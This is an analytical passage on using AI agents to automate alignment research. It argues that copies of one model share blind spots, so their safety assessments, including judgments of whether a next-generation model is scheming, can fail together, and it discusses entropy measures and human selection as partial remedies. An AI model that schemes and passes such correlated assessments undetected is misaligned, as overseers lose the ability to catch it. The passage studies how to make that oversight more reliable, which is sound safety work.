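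Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan for automating alignment in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is scheming. If the assessment is favourable, the new agents join the workforce that assesses the generation after them. Every assessment has to be right. Other sciences can recover from long-held mistakes. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and they abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. But a developer that wrongly declares an AI system safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

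### Many copies with the same blind spot

The calculation also assumed that each project's mistakes are independent of the others'. Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so many of their mistakes will be the same.

Suppose a widely used safety technique has a subtle flaw, and each of 100 researchers has a 3% chance of noticing it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If 100 copies of a model with the same 3% chance either all notice the flaw or all miss it, the chance remains 3%. Real copies differ a little because their outputs are partly random, and real researchers influence one another. But if a field replaced most of its people with copies of one model, its chance of noticing the flaw would fall towards 3%.

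The copies' agreement could also look like confirmation. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that the next model isn't scheming, and all relying on the same theory of how models behave. To put numbers on this, suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper makes the odds three times lower. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if we still think there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that the papers would then be no evidence either way, the chance of scheming is at least 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%. A hundred more papers that rely on the same theory wouldn't bring it below 5%.

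Wen and colleagues measured how quickly copies converge. They sorted their agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i at a given moment. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.2 bits. If six work on one family and three on another, H is 0.9, and if all nine work on the same one, it is zero. When the agents had no assigned directions, H fell quickly as they gathered in a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. The pool of ideas that Claude wrote in advance leaned the same way. More sampling, verification and debate reduced the problem but didn't remove it, which suggests that copies can't fully correct a shared preference by arguing with one another.

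Using models from several companies should help, but they may share blind spots too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, which means they were usually wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The paper suggests two possible causes, overlapping training data and similar training on human feedback.

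These correlations probably exaggerate the problem. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50% have perfectly correlated errors, because they make the same error on every event. Some of the correlation between models must come from events that nobody could have predicted. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the estimated similarity between models can almost vanish when an analyst changes the standard of comparison. For research, a sensible standard would be how often human researchers make the same mistakes, which is probably often.

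Copies can make a field more uniform even when people use them only as assistants. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but also more like each other. Each writer had good reason to use it, and none could see the loss of variety from their own story.

A person who selects among the copies' proposals can correct some of this. She can discard duplicates, favour unusual ideas and assign each copy a different direction, as Wen and colleagues did. She can also ask some copies to challenge an assumption the others rely on, or refuse to count ten papers as ten pieces of evidence when they all rely on the same assumption.

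But she can select only from what the copies propose. If the right direction appears in 5% of proposals, 50 independent proposals will include it 92% of the time. If the copies never propose it, generating more proposals won't help, and she would have to come up with it herself. Reading 5,000 proposals would also take her 500 hours, at the six minutes each that TASTE's researchers took.

The researcher who selects an imitator's proposals may also share its blind spot. If a developer trains the imitator on the records of alignment researchers and asks those same researchers to select its proposals, it will have learned their shared errors, and they are unlikely to reject a proposal for making an assumption they make themselves. A selector from a rival camp or another field would be better placed to object. Clymer's idea of imitating researchers from every camp could also help, provided the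 developer keeps the imitators separate. A single model trained to imitate the average of them all would rarely produce the minority views that might have exposed the mistake.
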